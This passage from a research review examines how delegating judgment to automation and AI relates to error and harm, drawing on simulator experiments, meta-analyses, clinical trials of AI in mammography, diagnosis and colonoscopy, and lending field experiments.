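In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). The added data largely address the objection about sample size, but they can't address the objection about what failed because they came from the same series of experiments.

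A related simulator experiment gives the lumberjack effect partial support at most. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe it in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which dates both this experiment and the nuclear sessions to 2002. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance when something failed. Most participants were engineers who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system, so the experiment resembled a real control room less closely.

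### What counts as a failure

By 2024 the dispute had turned to the meaning of "automation failure". Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions were too narrow or too broad to test predictions about human performance. In most laboratory experiments an isolated function stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason, whereas in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents a faulty sensor fed wrong data to software that then worked as programmed. Skraaning and Jamieson class the latter as a systemic failure. They also distinguish breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when the software enters a mode the operator cannot see.

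Mumaw replied in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should focus mainly on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when the automation works as designed. In another reply, *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed a complementary classification based on the well-known distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Chiou's reply, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure when the system under study includes more than the machine.

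The definition of failure affects any estimate of the propagation probability because it determines which events are counted. If a credit agency supplies a wrong record and a lender's model scores it correctly, there is no failure under a narrow definition, but the applicant still gets the wrong score. Readers who count the stuck valve in the nuclear experiment as a failure will conclude that more automation did not worsen its consequences, while those who count only errors by the procedure system will find no failures to study.

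Ranking real systems by automation proved just as difficult. In a 1998 nuclear experiment, two process experts and an engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's controllers, protection systems and automatic programs had done, and for how long. Their indices disagreed with one another and with the experts, and almost any classification was possible. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had abandoned rigid levels of automation in their policies. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system on and off in combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale.

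These cases show that two competent assessors could rank the same complex system's degree of delegation differently. That would weaken delegation as a legal criterion, even if it predicted harm well in experiments where the researchers had designed the levels themselves. The cases don't show that delegation has no effect on harm.

### Combinations of people and AI models

Most of the experiments described so far used conventional automation, often with students trained to take over. Research on AI advice instead usually tests whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together.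 The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss occurred in decision tasks, where people chose among set options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combination had a small advantage (g = 0.19). That advantage was not statistically significant, as only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

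The outcome depended more clearly on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One experiment in the meta-analysis shows both patterns. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

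Handing the whole decision to the model would therefore have reduced the error rate in the hotel task from 31 to 27 per cent, but raised it in the bird task from 10 to 27 per cent. More delegation can lower or raise the error rate depending on whether people can tell when the model is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments predate the strongest current models. If the pattern holds, human review will make the average result worse for more decisions as AI improves.

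These results provide less evidence about degrees of delegation than the number of experiments suggests, because nominal delegation hardly varied. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their combined result was slightly positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

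Explanations of the AI's advice and statements of its confidence made no significant difference. The type of participant, which ranged from doctors to online workers, also made no significant difference. This gives some reason to think that results from non-experts can be useful, but classifying images in an experiment, even for a doctor, is very different from running a plant as part of a crew.

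Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar view of explanations in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their decisions, and that simple or highly technical explanations may even strengthen misplaced trust. Putting more effort into verification made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations. An earlier review they discuss found that undue trust becomes more likely as the automation's output gets harder to verify. Users could therefore catch errors at very different rates in two systems with the same nominal delegation, if one produces a sum they can recalculate and the other a diagnosis that needs another scan to check.

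The stage of automation may still matter for AI advice, but the recent work offers more argument than data. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a decision when they mean only to support it. A typical tool analyses the case, recommends a decision and explains it, which leaves the user to assess a finished conclusion. They contrast this with tools that present evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any. The distinction resembles the boundary at action selection, but the paper is conceptual and does not test whether people catch more errors with the second kind of tool.

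### Delegation varies within experiments, domain only between them

Experimenters can vary the degree of automation while keeping the task, the software and the type of participant the same. If they also assign participants at random, they can attribute a difference in performance beyond chance to delegation. This is rarely possible with field data, because organizations choose what to automate and may automate the easy cases first.

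Each experiment covers a single domain, so domains can be compared only across experiments that also differ in other ways. The pilots and the engineering students, for example, differed in training, equipment and time pressure, so comparing their error rates would not isolate the effect of domain. Vaccaro and colleagues tested ten features that might explain why results differed between experiments, but domain was not among them. They found that the type of data mattered, but data type is a poor substitute for domain because a chest X-ray and a photograph of a bird are both images.

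The experiment on hotel reviews and birds comes closest to a comparison across fields, because it used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for each task. People and AI together made about three times as many errors with hotel reviews as with birds, although the nominal delegation was the same. The difference probably reflects what the participants knew, so subject matter can affect the propagation probability. The experiment doesn't test legal domains, since neither task is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

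The experiments also leave out most of what makes domain important. Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups' mean scores by the spread of scores in the experiment, so misidentifying a bird can count as much as missing a tumour. Kendall's tau discards even the size of the difference. Nobody loses a home or a job when a participant accepts bad advice in a simulation, so these experiments can help estimate the propagation probability but can't measure severity.

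## Trials with clinicians

Clinical studies, like the laboratory experiments, keep the application domain constant while delegation varies. They test trained professionals on work close to their own, and some follow real patients. The systems range from software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan to software that diagnoses an eye disease without a specialist. Some researchers plant wrong advice and count how often clinicians follow it. Others give the software more of the work and count missed disease and false alarms.

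### Planted errors in breast imaging

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

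| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate. For the inexperienced readers, it is below 22 per cent, the rate at which the reviewers in the lending example would just cover their cost. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

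The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system. Thirty per cent of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore takes the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not treat its figures as an estimate for routine screening. The real figures could be better, because radiologists may look harder when a patient is at stake, or worse, because those who rarely see the software fail have less reason to doubt it.

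This kind of deference may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second human opinion may therefore be a weaker check than it seems if the second person has already heard the first opinion.

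Dratsch and colleagues tested errors of commission. An eye-tracking study tested errors of omission with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test. Still, the prompts seem to have made readers miss cancers they would have found alone, even though the software only pointed at parts of an image, which is about as little delegation as a diagnostic tool can involve.

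Whether such a tool does harm overall depends on how often it errs. Suppose the AI misses 1 cancer in 10, and readers' sensitivity to those cancers drops by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. Readers still find more cancers with the prompts if their sensitivity to the other nine rises by more than about 3.6 points. If the AI misses half of all cancers, the gain on the other half must exceed 32 points.

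### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the cases.

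The physicians with the altered advice averaged 73.3 per cent on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with the altered advice also put the right diagnosis first in fewer cases (76.1 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent).

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases came with sound advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. In addition, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

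Nominally, physicians delegated almost no judgment to the model, since they did not have to open its recommendations. The course did not prevent the errors from doing damage, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so the trial did not test whether physicians without it would have done worse.

Physicians also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians difficult written cases and the usual reference sources, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. Handing these cases over to GPT-4 entirely would have produced better diagnoses than either group of physicians did. The researchers suggested that physicians had written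 poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation.

Physicians were more willing to change their minds in a second trial, reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four questions about the case. After each answer, they could consult GPT-4 and revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman.

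Much of that gain came from one question, about where to send the patient. Only 12 per cent of the physicians initially gave the right answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. GPT-4 recommended this in 2023, when the researchers prepared its response. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer that most of the physicians had chosen on their own. Physicians equally willing to follow that advice would have kept their wrong answer.

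*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger simulation in which 223 health professionals showed the same pattern. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Clinical training may protect people better than a course on AI does. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. Each case was a written report with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and every resident saw both sound and wrong estimates. The ten early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3 per cent of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3 per cent with a wrong one. When the AI estimate was wrongly low for a cancer, their accuracy fell from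 92 to 48 per cent. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost equally well with both, choosing correctly in 90.7 per cent of all cases with a sound estimate and 89.3 per cent with a wrong one.

The advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment, which suggests that the residents had an easier task. The reports described the findings in words, so the residents didn't have to find anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. Advanced residents gave them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents gave them 3.

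Most such studies fail to record how often clinicians would make the model's mistake without seeing its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) does record this. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, the assistant ran but the physicians couldn't see its output.

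When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of consultations where the physician could see it and 38.8 per cent of those where the physician could not. Difficult cases evidently mislead people and models in similar ways, so only the 17-point difference could be automation bias. With so few physicians, that difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Researchers who only count how often people end up with the model's wrong answer can overestimate effective delegation, because some of those matches would have occurred anyway.

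The assistant helped on balance, despite its errors. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of assisted consultations and 62.3 per cent of unassisted ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the unassisted physicians had no reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

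### Breast screening with fewer readers

Sweden's MASAI trial took place in a real screening programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks.

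So the software decided how much human attention each scan received, but it could not clear anyone by itself. Radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, though with less freedom than usual, because they had instructions to recall the 1 per cent of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues checked the results after about 80,000 women had enrolled. They had set 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women as the minimum for safety. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, or 1.2 and 2.1 per woman. Sánchez reports that in the full trial of almost 106,000 women, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without.

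Some of the extra cancers detected might never have made anyone ill, so a higher detection rate does not prove that fewer women come to harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are a better measure of missed disease. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more, which rules out the 20 per cent increase the researchers had set as their limit but does not establish a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

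Removing so many second readings probably did little harm because the software removed them where they were least useful. In earlier studies of the same version, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. In a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If those extra cancers had scores like the others, dropping the second reading for scores of 1 to 9 would miss only about 0.05 per 1,000. The real loss may be larger, because cancers that a first reader overlooks are probably subtler than average, but it could hardly approach the 1.4 per 1,000 that the AI group gained.

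The radiologists who remained in the process were also well qualified. Of the 16, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and nobody with two years or less could read an examination alone. All reading took place at one hospital. A programme that used the same triage rule with junior staff might get different results.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women delegated more to the same version of the software. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI classified about two-thirds of examinations as low-risk and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent.

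That is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer. At the interim stage of MASAI, the AI group had 44 more recalls and 41 more cancers, a ratio of about one to one. The greater delegation in Spain does not explain the false alarms, because the examinations that the AI cleared cannot have added any recalls. The increase must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read with the AI's advice. The main danger in the unread group is missed cancers, and counting those that standard reading would also miss takes years of follow-up.

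*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, adds two prospective trials. The South Korean AI-STREAM study compares a single radiologist with and without AI support, and the ScreenTrustCAD study compares two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI, and with AI alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's programme, in which two radiologists read each examination independently. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the programme's detection rates as 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The table orders the strategies by how much of the radiologists' reading the AI replaced.

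| Strategy | Radiologists' reading replaced | Change in cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, one radiologist with AI support | None | +14% |
| Germany, two radiologists with AI support | None | +18% |
| MASAI, one or two radiologists depending on AI score | 44% | +29% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI | One of two readers | +4% |
| Spain, low-risk examinations unread | 64% | +15% |
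| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | Both readers | −2% |

Detection does not decline steadily as the AI takes over more of the reading, and the small drop in the last row could be due to chance. The studies differ in country, software and standard practice, so the order of the middle rows means little. The last row also overstates the degree of delegation. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD also read the examinations without seeing the AI's results, and examinations that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference. "AI alone" is therefore an estimate of what the AI would have contributed without the two readers, and people still decided whom to recall.

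A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee the same error rate in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography model on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, where its sensitivity was 54.1 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. When the researchers ran the model on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a scan. The domain and the planned division of work had not changed, but a hospital that kept the old threshold would have had a different error rate.

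### Autonomous diagnosis and advisory alerts

The system with the most delegated judgment in Sánchez's review screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It reads images of the retina and gives a result without a specialist checking them. In a prospective trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Both figures met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

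The Epic Sepsis Model has far less authority. It alerts hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaves every decision to them. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, it detected 33 per cent of sepsis episodes. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to respond to about eight to find one real case.

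The autonomous retinal system missed 13 per cent of sick patients and the advisory sepsis model missed 67 per cent, but the harm also depends on what happens to the missed cases. No specialist catches the retinal system's misses on the day. If hospital staff recognized more than about 81 per cent of the sepsis cases that the model missed, a smaller share of sick patients would go undetected than with the retinal system. The validation study measured the model's accuracy and did not establish whether staff recognized that many.

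A missing alert does harm if staff take it as reassurance, as the readers in the eye-tracking study may have done with unmarked cancers. Otherwise, it leaves patients no worse off than they would be without the software. False alerts can also do harm by taking up time that other patients need.

Other alerts work well. At four stroke centres, researchers introduced software that looks for a blocked large artery on a brain scan and messages the treatment team. Clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner among the 243 treated patients, although the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better. Stroke and sepsis alerts delegate about the same amount of judgment to the software, but a specialist can confirm a blocked artery by looking at the scan, and there is no equivalent image for early sepsis.

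Clinicians cannot detect some errors by checking one case at a time. Staff who received sepsis alerts could see that a particular alert was false, but not that the model was missing two-thirds of all sepsis cases. Obermeyer and colleagues found another such error in a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness, and it selected too few Black patients because less is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, ranking patients by a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor reviewing an individual score could not have noticed the bias. Requiring a human to sign off does very little to stop such an error from spreading.

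### A chatbot's report before the appointment

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, questioned patients about their symptoms, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. A primary care doctor would normally do this work. One group of patients used PreA alone, a second used it with help from staff, and a third went straight to the specialist.

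Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Help from staff made no significant difference to how long consultations lasted or how patients and specialists rated them.

The researchers then checked whether specialists were copying the chatbot by trying to tell from the clinical notes which patients had used PreA. They did little better than chance, which they regard as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt its conclusions.

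That claim is stronger than the data support. In two-thirds of cases the specialist's diagnosis agreed with PreA's, and in most of the others the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. A specialist who would have reached the same diagnosis anyway writes the same note whether or not they relied on the report. Notes by specialists who relied on it would differ from notes by those who didn't only where PreA was wrong, and the comparison of notes did not analyze those cases separately. In questionnaires, 63 of the 111 specialists named the preliminary diagnoses as one of PreA's most valuable features, which suggests they paid attention to them.

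Specialists saved more than a minute per patient and spent only 15 seconds reading the report, so they clearly delegated some of their work, most likely history-taking. The trial measured time and satisfaction, so it can't show whether patients' health improved or suffered. It also provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot for advice at home, since everyone in the trial saw a specialist during the same visit.

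### Skill after the software is switched off

Delegation could also cause harm in work that people do without the software. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible adenomas on the live video. Adenomas are growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Endoscopists find them in more patients while the software is on. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent.

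In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for detecting polyps. They counted only colonoscopies performed without the software. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) during the three months before its introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) during the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for other differences.

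Sánchez accepts the finding as an early signal but criticizes the design. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so a seasonal change or a change in the patients could explain the drop. For example, if endoscopists had started using the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas. Three months in one country also can't show that a loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. Even a real drop might come from how the clinics organized their work rather than from a loss of skill.

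Taken at face value, the loss would still be smaller than the gain. If a clinic's detection rate fell by 6 points without the software, as in Poland, and rose by 14.4 points with it, as in Repici's trial, the clinic would find fewer adenomas overall only if it left the software off in more than about 70 per cent of colonoscopies. With Wang's gain of 8.8 points, the figure is about 60 per cent. These are rough numbers from different populations, but a clinic that uses the software only occasionally would have more reason to worry than one that always uses it.

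A classification based on nominal delegation would miss this sort of harm, because software that highlights a spot on a screen ranks near the bottom of any scale of delegation. A catch rate measured while the software was running would also miss it.

### Delegation, error rates and independent checks

Across these studies, harm did not rise steadily with delegation. The model's error rate seems to have mattered more, but the effects of the two are hard to separate because hospitals and regulators don't assign authority at random. The retinal system had to meet its targets in a prospective trial. Hospitals adopted the sepsis model without independent evaluation, perhaps because they expected staff to catch its mistakes. If only well-tested models are allowed to work alone, autonomous systems will look safe as a group even though any given model would do more harm unchecked. Letting the sepsis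 model decide who receives antibiotics would almost certainly hurt more patients than its alerts do.

How people check the model probably matters too. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI's results. In MASAI, they read each scan before seeing the AI's marks, although they already knew the scan's risk score. The physicians in the chest pain study gave their own answer before they saw GPT-4's. All three studies had good results. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, readers saw the suggested rating from the start and made errors by following it. But that experiment included deliberate errors and the other studies did not, so comparing them does not show how much an independent first judgment helps.

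Sánchez points instead to how hard the output is to verify, which Romeo and Conti also discuss. A clinician can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI improved detection in screening and colonoscopy but GPT-4 did little to help physicians. It is still a hypothesis, and the copilot study is some evidence against it, because displayed diagnoses did help there.

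The evidence of benefit is also much stronger than the evidence of harm, which may be due more to how the research is done than to how the systems perform. Sánchez points out that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. The eye-tracking study tested 10 readers and the trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians, while MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women. Researchers can't plant errors in a real screening programme, so the large trials can only record the errors the software happens to make.

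All of these systems are medical, so their domain cannot explain why some did better than others. Medicine also covers very different stakes, since untreated sepsis can kill within days while retinopathy usually develops over years. A narrower category, such as sepsis alerts, would reflect the severity of a missed case much better, but it would still group a model that finds a third of cases with one that finds nearly all of them.

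## Lending data and field experiments in credit

Lenders record how their loans turn out, and a few have randomly assigned applications to either software or a person. Credit data can therefore show how delegation relates to harm in ordinary business, without planted errors or simulated cases. The main drawback is that lenders track their own losses far better than those of the applicants they reject.

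### How a credit decision is built

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how lenders in the United States decide on car loans. A dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders. Each obtains a credit report and usually a credit score, and many add a score of their own. Software then checks the scores, the size of the loan relative to the car's value, and the buyer's debts relative to income. It approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. The analyst, who cannot fully see how the software reached its result, judges the case independently and may ask for a larger deposit or a guarantor. The interest rate depends on the application's risk tier.

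A lender can delegate judgment when verifying data, estimating risk, applying the cut-off, setting the price or making exceptions. One bank might automate payroll checks and leave the decision to an officer, while another uses a score to decide who gets a loan but lets the branch set the interest rate. Choosing the cut-off also takes judgment, but managers do it once, in advance, for thousands of applicants. A score can also determine the outcome when an officer nominally makes the decision, which is why the EU's highest court treated some scores as decisions in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

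These decisions can cause four kinds of harm, and lenders' records reveal some much better than others.

| Harm | Who bears it | What lenders' records show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | Applicants who would have repaid | Very little, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay |
| Discriminatory pricing | Borrowers who pay more than others with the same risk | The price, but often not the borrower's race |
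| Default | The lender and the borrower | Nearly every case |
| Exclusion | People with thin credit files, who have borrowed too little to score well | Only the people who apply |

Reducing one harm can increase another. A lender that raises its cut-off will have fewer defaults but will refuse more people who would have repaid. A study that measures only defaults might therefore count a stricter lender as a safer one.

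### Experiments with human discretion

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether people improve on a machine's recommendation. They worked with a company that scores businesses for trade creditors, the suppliers that let customers pay later. Costello sits on the company's advisory board. A neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit line for each supplier to offer. At the end of November 2018, about half of the 428 lenders in the experiment, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line based on their own knowledge.

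The lenders with the slider increased their deviation from the machine's recommendations by 18 per cent more than the control group did. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell by 13 per cent more than in the control group's. Delegating less judgment to the model therefore reduced harm, at least to the lenders.

The improvement came only from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model probably had little data. The control group did just as well with public companies and with private firms that had accounts. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider ended up with worse payers. They may have accepted the risk to win business, since their sales orders grew much more than the control group's.

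The experiment compared some discretion with more discretion, and did not test a machine working alone. The amounts suppliers lent already differed from the recommended line by 62 per cent on average. In *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland also questions whether private knowledge explains the results, because the extra deviations were concentrated on newer clients, whom lenders had less time to get to know. The slider may instead have drawn attention to the credit line. Costello and colleagues reply that lenders investigate new customers thoroughly, while the model has few past transactions to go on.

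In a more direct comparison, a large US car lender began in 2013 to assign each application at random, with equal probability, to a human underwriter or an automated system. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications, which produced 140,000 loans. The underwriters used guidelines to place borrowers in risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the automated system used the same kinds of risk factors in a regression equation.

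The machine's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of about 7 per cent. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse as loans became riskier and more complex.

Underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. The lender required special approval and a higher rate for risky borrowers whose loans exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value. Underwriters were bidding against other lenders, so they could win more loans by offering good rates to risky borrowers just below that limit. Automating the decision removed their opportunity to do this, and after three years the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

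Borrowers did not receive all of the benefit, because they paid 0.44 percentage points more interest under the machine, or about $88 a year on a balance of $20,000. The experiment provides little evidence about wrongful refusals, because only about 7 per cent of the applications became loans with observable performance.

Discretion helped with the firms that were hardest to assess but hurt with the most complex car loans, probably because the people in the two experiments had different knowledge and motives. Suppliers deal with their customers repeatedly and bear the loss if a customer doesn't pay, whereas car underwriters work from a file and want to win the deal. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in small business lending. Loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when the decision drew on soft information, such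 as impressions of the owner, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

How loan officers use their discretion also matters. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Such encouragement changes effective delegation but not nominal delegation.

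### Racial gaps after automation

Human discretion can also hurt applicants. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to US small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan and set its size and terms, so lenders had no credit risk to weigh. Many received far more applications than their staff could process, however, and had to choose whom to serve first.

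Fintech lenders, which work online and had automated the most, made 26.5 per cent of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 3.3 per cent for small banks, which had automated the least. This gap alone doesn't show that automation made the difference, because the lenders also differed in location, loan size and customers. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at small banks that automated their processing during the program. Compared with similar banks that did not automate, their share of loans to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4 per cent. The effect was 4.3 points after the researchers accounted for the firms' size, location and other characteristics.

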